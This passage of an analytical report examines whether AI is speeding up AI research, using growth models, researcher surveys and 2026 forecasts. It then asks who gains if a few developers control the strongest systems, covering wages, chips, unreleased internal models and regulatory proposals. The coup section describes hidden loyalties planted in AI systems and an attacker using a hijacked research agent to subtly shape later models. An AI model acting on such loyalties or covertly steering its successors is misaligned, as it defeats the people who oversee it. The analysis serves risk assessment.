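| Crowding, p | 0.15 to 0.6 | 0.3 | 4.3 years | 4.5 years |

r makes the most difference. At 3.6, software reaches its ceiling within the year, so the distance to that ceiling decides the outcome, which would be 6, 11 or about 16 years of progress. With r at 1.2, progress slows long before the ceiling and the distance matters much less.

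How r declines matters as much as its starting value. If r stayed at 1.2 until the ceiling instead of falling steadily, the middle case would cover all 11 years of progress in under 11 months. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that their assumption of a steady decline could be badly wrong in either direction. Returns might hold up until software is close to its limits, or collapse much earlier if further gains require huge experiments.

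Most of the inputs are judgements. Davidson and Houlden start from the measured r of 1.4 for image recognition. As in Forethought's earlier essay, they adjust it for new capabilities and fixed hardware, and they also allow for research getting harder before full automation arrives. These adjustments first raise r to about 4 and then lower it to 1.2. One of them uses OpenAI's slower estimate for image recognition, but the adjustments are much larger than the gap between 1.2 and the threshold.

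The estimate of the initial speed-up in software progress comes mainly from asking five AI researchers. Their answers implied a tenfold speed-up when they were asked for the total, and a 28-fold speed-up when they were asked about each source of improvement separately. A simple economic model gives 15-fold. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower central estimate of eightfold, partly because earlier AI systems will already have found some of the easy improvements.

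The least certain input is how much software can improve before it reaches its limits. They assume that training the first fully automated researchers takes about 10,000 times as much computation as a human brain performs in 30 years of learning, give or take a factor of 100. They then guess that learning could become another 10,000 to 10 billion times as efficient as the brain's, because AI systems can study better material for far longer and the brain is biologically limited. Together, these estimates imply that software could improve by 6 to 16 factors of ten. By comparison, the 700-fold gain for matching GPT-2 since 2019 is less than three factors of ten.

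### Why an acceleration may be only a spurt

Representing software with a single smooth curve also leaves out the possibility that AI improves only some parts of it. In that case, the acceleration could be one of the "growth spurts" that Cunningham and colleagues expect.

Such a spurt could end soon. In the earlier example, two processes each use half of the computing power and AI improves only one. Suppose the feedback loop starts at twice the strength it needs to sustain itself. Once that process is three times as efficient, its share of the computing power has fallen from a half to a quarter, and the loop is barely strong enough to sustain itself. By then, total efficiency has risen by only 50 per cent. Progress would then slow until AI learned to improve the other process too.

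Low ceilings have a similar effect. Code that runs at half its maximum efficiency can double in efficiency only once more, while three years of progress consists of 24 doublings of software. Kinds of improvement can run out, as they did for the agents in METR's NanoGPT test, so an acceleration needs new ones to continue for that long.

A series of spurts could still add up to a long acceleration if AI kept becoming able to do new parts of the work. The first spurt would look much the same from outside whether or not another followed, so it would be hard to extrapolate from a year of fast progress.

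### What the forecasts predict

Published forecasts often seem to disagree more than they do, because some are about the speed of progress and others are about what AI can do without people. Cunningham and colleagues cite one of each kind. In METR's 2025 pilot study, experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) estimated the chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic predicted when AI would be able to build its own successor.

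The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts several times. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) forecasts an "automated coder", AI so useful for coding that an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts a "superhuman AI researcher", which a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

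| Forecast | What it predicts | Probability or date |
|---|---|---|
| METR pilot, August 2025 | Effective compute growing three times as fast by 2029 | Median of 20% from experts, 8% from superforecasters |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated coder | Median of mid-2028, previously late 2029 |
| Jack Clark, May 2026 | AI that could build its own successor without people | 60% by the end of 2028 |
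| Daniel Kokotajlo, August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% before 2029 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely during 2027, without a substantial deliberate slowdown |

Clark's 60 per cent and the superforecasters' 8 per cent are compatible in principle. A company might have a system that can build its successor but not use it that way, and even full automation might not triple the pace. But the pilot's forecasts now look low. METR already estimates roughly a doubling for Anthropic, and puts a tripling at the edge of what it would find unsurprising, though Anthropic's pace may not be typical of the industry.

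METR's November report led directly to the latest revision. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had reported only slightly shorter timelines. Three months later, Lifland and colleagues used METR's figures to calculate that AI was making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. This put the speed-up five months ahead of AI 2027, the group's 2025 scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027.

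That is a big change for the group. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) had found that measurable quantities were progressing at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, which they later raised to about 75 per cent. The two findings are compatible because one concerns overall progress and the other AI's contribution to it. But the 1.7 figure depends on METR's very uncertain guess that AI causes about 80 per cent of the acceleration, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence. If AI caused only half of the acceleration, the figure would be about 1.45.

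thezvi reacted differently to the same report, changing his views only slightly because he already expected rapid progress. He notes that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of just 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. He also quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates from Anthropic's data on the share of research that Claude leads and predicts nearly full automation at the end of 2027. That share can rise without research getting faster, so it is a weak basis for predicting speed.

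In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates that a doubled pace of progress means algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast as before, since researchers improve algorithms but not the amount of training compute. If labour and experiments matter equally, that requires four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy improvements sooner, so she puts the current gain in labour at about tenfold. She says a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

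The condition is crucial because, by Cotra's own reasoning, the gain in labour has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Davidson and Houlden's formula shows how much difference it makes. If research starts at twice the old pace, the first year yields about one year of progress when r is 1.2 and almost 11 when r is 3.6. The formula also assumes full automation, which Anthropic hasn't reached.

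The strongest recent evidence against the early dates is in Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. It reports that between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems complete 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly than AI 2027 or extrapolations of METR's benchmark predicted. This is compatible with METR's finding that most of the benefit at Anthropic came from assisting people. But a superhuman AI researcher has to do long, messy projects alone, so Naam's evidence is directly relevant to forecasts of one in 2027. He uses little or no data from Anthropic, which he says has released less detail than OpenAI, so progress there may be different.

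### Slowing down on purpose

Most of these calculations describe what could happen if nobody intervened. Davidson and Houlden explicitly assume that the company never pauses to let people understand new developments, make the systems safe or assess legal risks.

Even short pauses would slow progress substantially. Suppose the company in the simulation stopped for three months of checks after each year's worth of progress. In the middle case, progress in the first year would fall from 4.4 years' worth to about 2.4. With r at 3.6, it would fall from 11 to about four, because the research between the pauses would take only weeks or days. The faster the acceleration, the more the overall pace would depend on the length of the checks.

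Whether companies would accept such pauses is a political question. ETV Bharat reports that on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei called for the AI industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump opposed it. A company that pauses alone risks falling behind its rivals, so a voluntary slowdown probably needs a way for companies to check on each other.

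The companies have begun to discuss how that might work. Anthropic has committed to admitting outside evaluators, and thezvi reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI will also allow some form of this. Amodei has since published a second essay on what legislation should include. OpenAI has suggested monitoring the pace by tracking the perplexity of its base models, a measure of how badly they predict text. This measure would be hard to dispute, but it would miss improvements developers make after the first phase of training, such as those from reinforcement learning.

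Local opposition to data centres could also slow progress, even without any agreement between companies. According to figures from The Economist cited by Cunningham and colleagues, at least 20 American data centre projects fell through because of local opposition in the first three months of 2026, and cancelled projects were worth $85 billion over three years. That is small beside the nearly $1 trillion a year in capital spending that Epoch AI reports, but the opposition could grow.

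Building fewer new data centres would do little to stop an acceleration that can sustain itself on existing chips. It would matter much more if r is below one, because long-run progress then depends on a growing supply of chips. It could also reduce AI companies' revenue, and so the money they have for further research.

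## Who gains if a few actors control the most capable systems?

Accelerating progress makes a head start more valuable. Suppose two developers follow the same path of progress, one six months behind the other. If capability doubles every six months, the leader is always twice as capable. If instead the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 20 per cent less time than the last, the leader is about 2.8 times as capable when it completes its third doubling and 4.4 times when it completes its fifth. The table adds a case in which progress slows down.

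| Doublings the leader has completed | Leader's advantage if each doubling takes 20% less time | If every doubling takes six months | If each doubling takes 20% more time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0-fold | 2.0-fold | 2.0-fold |
| 3 | 2.8-fold | 2.0-fold | 1.6-fold |
| 5 | 4.4-fold | 2.0-fold | 1.4-fold |
| 10 | 26-fold | 2.0-fold | 1.1-fold |

The follower reaches every level exactly six months after the leader, so its lag in time never grows. If progress later levels off, the follower catches up. A temporary lead therefore matters most if the leader can turn it into something lasting, such as control of scarce chips or political power.

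The gap would keep widening like this without more chips or staff only if the acceleration sustained itself, and Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the feedback isn't yet strong enough for that. A one-off increase in pace would have a smaller effect. If both developers' doubling time fell from six months to three, roughly the change in pace METR found at Anthropic, a six-month lead would grow from a twofold advantage to a fourfold one and stay there.

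Leads in AI capability usually seem to be a year or less. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei wrote in an essay of 30 November that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Outsiders can't easily check this because some of the best models are secret.

### Models that only their developer can use

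Amodei also announced in the essay that Anthropic had paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at flagging misuse. A week earlier, Mills (2026) had reported similar worries, based on more than two dozen sources, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* for the news site Axios. The debate now includes whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, according to Yeni Şafak's summary, *Anthropic, OpenAI grapple with unreleased AI models, Axios reports*.

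The companies say they hold these models back for safety, but doing so also gives them an advantage. Their own researchers can use an unreleased model to help build the next one, while rivals and customers only have access to an older one.

In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, AI podcast host Patel (2026) expects the gap between internal and public models to grow, because a delay of the same length covers more progress as progress speeds up. A three-month delay puts public models behind by a factor of 1.4 if capability doubles every six months, and by a factor of four if it doubles every month and a half. Releasing a model also takes work that doesn't advance AI research, such as building safety filters, dealing with lawyers and teaching the model to design slides. Patel adds that companies may fear a political reaction if each release threatens more jobs,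 and may expect to earn far more by reaching superintelligence first than by selling today's models.

The last reason is weaker while companies depend on customers to pay for their computing. A company that stops releasing models can lose those customers to its rivals. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. Investors could fund a secretive company for a time, but they would have to take its progress largely on trust. Keeping every good model secret is therefore more plausible for a company that expects its systems to take over research soon than for one that needs years of funding.

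The size of the present advantage is unclear. Business Today's *Stop training new models* repeats a claim from the Axios report that the unreleased models are far more capable than the public ones, but gives no test results. Sarma and colleagues point out that the leading companies don't systematically report how much computing power they give to AI-directed experiments, or how much of the improvement in their models comes from AI-produced ideas. METR saw some of Anthropic's internal data, but the company redacted much of the evidence to avoid helping other developers go faster. If the redactions work, they may slow a dangerous race, and they also protect Anthropic's lead.

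The public can benefit from some of a model's discoveries even if the model is not released. Any mathematician can use the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that an unreleased version of Claude helped to find. If the same model found a better training method, the developer would probably keep the method a trade secret, so the public is likely to gain least from the discoveries that matter most for the feedback loop.

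### Chips and the money to buy them

A developer with more chips can run more AI researchers and more experiments. Suppose AI does all the research at two developers that never learn from each other, and one always has twice as many chips as the other as both stocks grow. In the growth model with r below one, the larger developer's algorithms eventually become 2^(r/(1−r)) times as efficient as its rival's, which is 16 times if r is 0.8 but 1.4 if r is one third. If r is above one, the gap never levels off. A modest advantage in chips could become a very large advantage in algorithms, although at r = 0.8 this would take several years, and any copying would reduce it.

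Some of the companies with the best models, including OpenAI and Anthropic, rent much of their computing from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. If a shortage of chips limits research, these cloud companies can charge more and take part of the gain. Google is in an unusually strong position because it designs its own chips, rents out computing and develops leading models.

A leading company could reinforce its lead by using its revenue to buy more chips, as in the investment loops that economists study in the wider economy. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and had been growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026.

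Most of the change in these figures may come from the mix of companies rather than from a strengthening loop. Todd puts OpenAI's revenue growth at three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's at tenfold. If OpenAI has 90 per cent of their combined revenue and grows 3.5-fold, while Anthropic has 10 per cent and grows tenfold, the total grows 4.2-fold. Once each has half, the total grows almost sevenfold, even though neither company is growing faster than before.

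The figures are also evidence against the idea that an early lead in revenue sustains itself. Anthropic grew faster even though OpenAI started with much more revenue. The race has had few serious competitors so far, but their order has changed. These figures come from a market in which people still do much of the research and investors are willing to back a challenger. They would be less reassuring if AI systems did the research and the leader could turn each month's revenue directly into more of those systems.

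### From wages to capital

As long as AI mainly assists people, those who use it well may earn more. Once machines can do a researcher's whole job, or anyone else's, more of the income goes to the machines' owners. In the simplest model in Trammell and Korinek, machines and people are perfect substitutes, so total output is the sum of what each produces. Suppose machines produce 40 units and people produce 60. If the machines' output doubles every two years and people's stays the same, machines produce 1,280 units after ten years, and labour's share of income falls from 60 per cent to about 4.5 per cent.

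No worker in this example earns less than before. Labour's share of income collapses because total income grows so much while wages stay constant. If people and machines differ even slightly in what they do well, wages can rise quickly, because plentiful machines make the human contribution more valuable.

Wages can also fall. In another of Trammell and Korinek's examples, owners can use their capital either for robots that work alone or for equipment that helps human workers. Better robots draw capital away from the equipment, which leaves workers less productive. If equipment has a weight of one third in production with human workers, doubling the efficiency of robots cuts wages by about 29 per cent. Wages avoid falling only if technology that makes people more productive improves at least half as fast as the robots.

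Natural resources limit growth, but income still shifts from labour to capital. If land's share of income is fixed at 5 per cent, full automation raises capital's share from 33 to 95 per cent, and labour's share approaches zero. Trammell and Korinek think the outlook for wages is worse in this case.

Some human work may keep its value because customers want a person to do it. Korinek suggests childcare, sport, the arts, religious services and the oversight of AI. Trammell and Korinek also note that spending on horses never fell to zero after cars replaced them. However, far fewer horses work now, so the comparison offers workers limited reassurance.

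A shift of income from wages to capital would not by itself put a few companies in control, because pension funds and small savers own capital too. However, Trammell and Korinek cite evidence that people who live mainly on wages save less than those who live mainly on capital, so ownership might become more concentrated as the wage share fell. The models describe a future in which machines can replace people almost everywhere, but so far, despite a great deal of automation, capital's share of American business income has risen by only seven percentage points since 1950, according to Jones and Tonetti's figures.

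### Political power

A large enough lead in AI could also bring political power. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, starts from the fact that nobody can seize or hold a country alone. A leader needs soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the state running, and either group can refuse. AI systems that did this work obediently would remove that check.

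The report describes several routes to such a takeover. A head of government could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that are loyal to him personally. Someone inside an AI company could build a hidden loyalty into systems that the government or the army later adopts. A small group could have sole access to AI that is exceptionally good at strategy or cyberattacks. Sarma and colleagues also note that AI research agents already have insider access to a company's code, data and models, so an attacker who took control of one could subtly influence the systems it helps to build.

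None of this is evidence that a coup is likely. The plotters would still need weapons, and armed forces might refuse to hand these over to AI systems. Courts, rival companies and foreign governments could also react. The argument best supports deciding early who may give orders to government AI systems, because the people who could object to a bad decision may later be replaced.

### Could one country outgrow the rest?

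A country might also become dominant without a coup or a war, because its economy grew faster than everyone else's. Forethought's deliberately speculative *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) explores this possibility. If machines can do all work, output pays for more machines, which produce more output, and growth may speed up as an economy gets larger. Suppose one economy initially produces 60 units and grows by 6 per cent a year, while another produces 40 and grows by 4 per cent, with each growth rate rising in proportion to output. They produce 150 and 67 units after ten years, and 600 and 100 after 15, when the larger economy's share of their combined output has risen from 60 to 86 per cent.

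Trade makes this harder for a single country. The United States has about a quarter of world output. If it cut itself off, other countries could trade with one another and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to begin with. Forethought notes that Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and that a comparable rise would take the United States to about 70 per cent. That figure makes sense if the ratio of American output to everyone else's rises eightfold, from 1:3 to 8:3, since a share of a quarter cannot itself rise eightfold. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

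No country can make everything it needs, either. Making advanced chips depends on factories and machines in many countries, and replacing them all would take a long time. Forethought replies that a leader could separate gradually, or accept a temporary loss. If a sudden break cut everyone's output to a third, the leader's share would not change. But this holds only if the damage is evenly spread, and a country that lost its only source of chipmaking machines might fall behind one that lost only customers.

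The objection Forethought finds most convincing is that other countries can copy what the leader invents. To prevent this, a government would have to stop its companies from making profitable sales abroad, at a large cost to its citizens. A group that had seized power might do this. An alliance that wanted to outgrow authoritarian rivals might also do it, by extending today's export controls on AI chips. Forethought concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a concerted effort to prevent copying. It considers the same outcome less likely for a single company, though still "strikingly plausible".

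### Copying, competition and scarce inputs

AI developers have so far found it easy to copy each other's advances. Forethought's examples include OpenAI's reasoning model o1, which others found easier to reproduce after OpenAI published a graph showing that the model gave better answers when it thought for longer. The Chinese company DeepSeek then built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods. Developers can also train a model on the answers of a rival's model, and researchers who change jobs take their knowledge with them.

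Some of these routes may close if AI systems take over research. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the essay *could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that leaks and spying would fall sharply because no human would know the important secrets any more. The commenter also expects it to be easy to stop the AI systems themselves from leaking. Experience in 2026 gives little support for that expectation, since Business Today reports that companies have had trouble controlling their own models even in internal tests. But the point about people is a good one, because staff who change jobs can spread only the knowledge they have.

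Open models, which anyone can download and run, limit what developers of the best models can charge. They are estimated to be roughly four months behind the best public models. Suppose the best model is worth $100 to a customer, and an open one is worth $90 and costs $10 to run. The open model leaves the customer $80 better off, so the best model's developer can charge no more than $20. Without the open model, it could charge almost $100. Todd also expects prices to be below the value of the work because of fierce competition from open models.

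An open model that trails the best released model by four months would protect customers much less if progress accelerated rapidly. The leading model would be 1.6 times as capable as the open one if capability doubled every six months, but 16 times as capable if it doubled every month, and the open model might then be of little use for the same work. Open models are also more than four months behind the models that companies keep for themselves. Although today's low prices are good evidence that users benefit now, they are a weak guide to what would happen if one developer pulled far ahead.

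Innovators have usually kept only a small part of the value they create. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), William Nordhaus estimated that they kept about 2 per cent between 1948 and 2001, with most of the rest going to consumers. AI companies may keep more if rivals can't copy them. Cheap services don't give customers any say in how a company uses its most powerful systems.

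Owners of scarce inputs can also take a large share of the gains. Forethought gives the example of American AI systems that tell workers in a German factory how to build better robots. A single AI company could charge a monopoly price for the advice and keep most of the gain. If several competed, the German owners might keep most of it, because they would have the only factory and a choice of advisers. The new robots would also be in Germany, where others could study them. The same logic applies to owners of power stations, mines and chip factories, and to workers whose tasks AI can't do. These gains go to whoever happens to control a bottleneck, so they are spread more widely than AI companies' profits, but not necessarily fairly.

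### Proposals to check control or share the gains

Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes the law that Amodei's essay proposes, which would apply only to frontier developers. They would have to assess risks when they begin to train a model or use it internally, as well as when they release it. Government agencies or licensed outside testers would test the models, and regulators could block any that posed an unacceptable risk. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help build its successors, except for safety work, and an agency could extend the wait. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait.

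In Burtsev's model with a reproduction number of 1.2, a small lead grows almost ninefold a year if generations are a month apart. Adding a 14-day wait between generations reduces this to about 4.5-fold, and adding 90 days reduces it to about 1.7-fold. A wait that applied to everyone would therefore keep leaders from pulling away so quickly, but if a strong rival abroad ignored it, the wait would help that rival pull away.

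Brivael Le Pogam, the co-founder of an AI video company, objects that the plan concentrates power in the regulator. Freedom Bunker quotes his complaint that Amodei discusses how to align AI but not how to align the officials who could shut it down. Le Pogam also expects large companies to write rules that keep newcomers out. The law would exempt smaller developers, but it could make their last step to the frontier expensive.

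Patel would keep the waiting period but require the company to offer the model to the public for at least 90 days before using it to build a successor. This would directly limit the advantage of secret models. One objection is that some models may be too dangerous to release. Patel replies that a model too poorly controlled for the public is also too dangerous to use for building the next generation. This reply is persuasive if the danger comes from the model itself, but less so if it comes from malicious users, because a company can choose its staff more carefully than its customers. Patel would also let public models refuse to do frontier AI research. Customers would then get better tools, but only the developer could use the model for frontier research, the use that matters most for its lead.

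Amodei also proposes placing outside evaluators inside every frontier company, with access similar to an employee's, much as bank supervisors work. Evaluators could notice hidden loyalties or unexpected research progress long before the public could. But METR's assessment showed that little of the evidence may reach anyone else. A company could still redact what its evaluators found unless the law limited such redactions. Wider disclosure, however, could help rivals catch up in a race that many people want to slow.

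Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. A ban that worked worldwide would prevent anyone from gaining the largest lead. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, considers a halt neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build such systems first. Anthropic profits from continued development, but his objection doesn't depend on his motives. A national ban would need some way to verify that other countries were complying.

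All these measures concern control, and none shares out the income. In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a "windfall clause", under which AI companies would promise to give away part of any future profits above a very high level, such as 1 per cent of world output. The promise costs little to make while such profits are unlikely, but it would be hardest to enforce against a company rich and powerful enough to owe the money.

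Governments could instead tax capital or hold shares in AI companies through a public fund. If capital earned 95 per cent of all income, a 20 per cent tax on it would raise 19 per cent of output, enough to pay everyone a substantial income in a much richer economy. But only some governments could collect such a tax. A country with no AI companies, few chips and a workforce that machines had replaced would have little to tax, and its people would depend on the generosity of countries with more.
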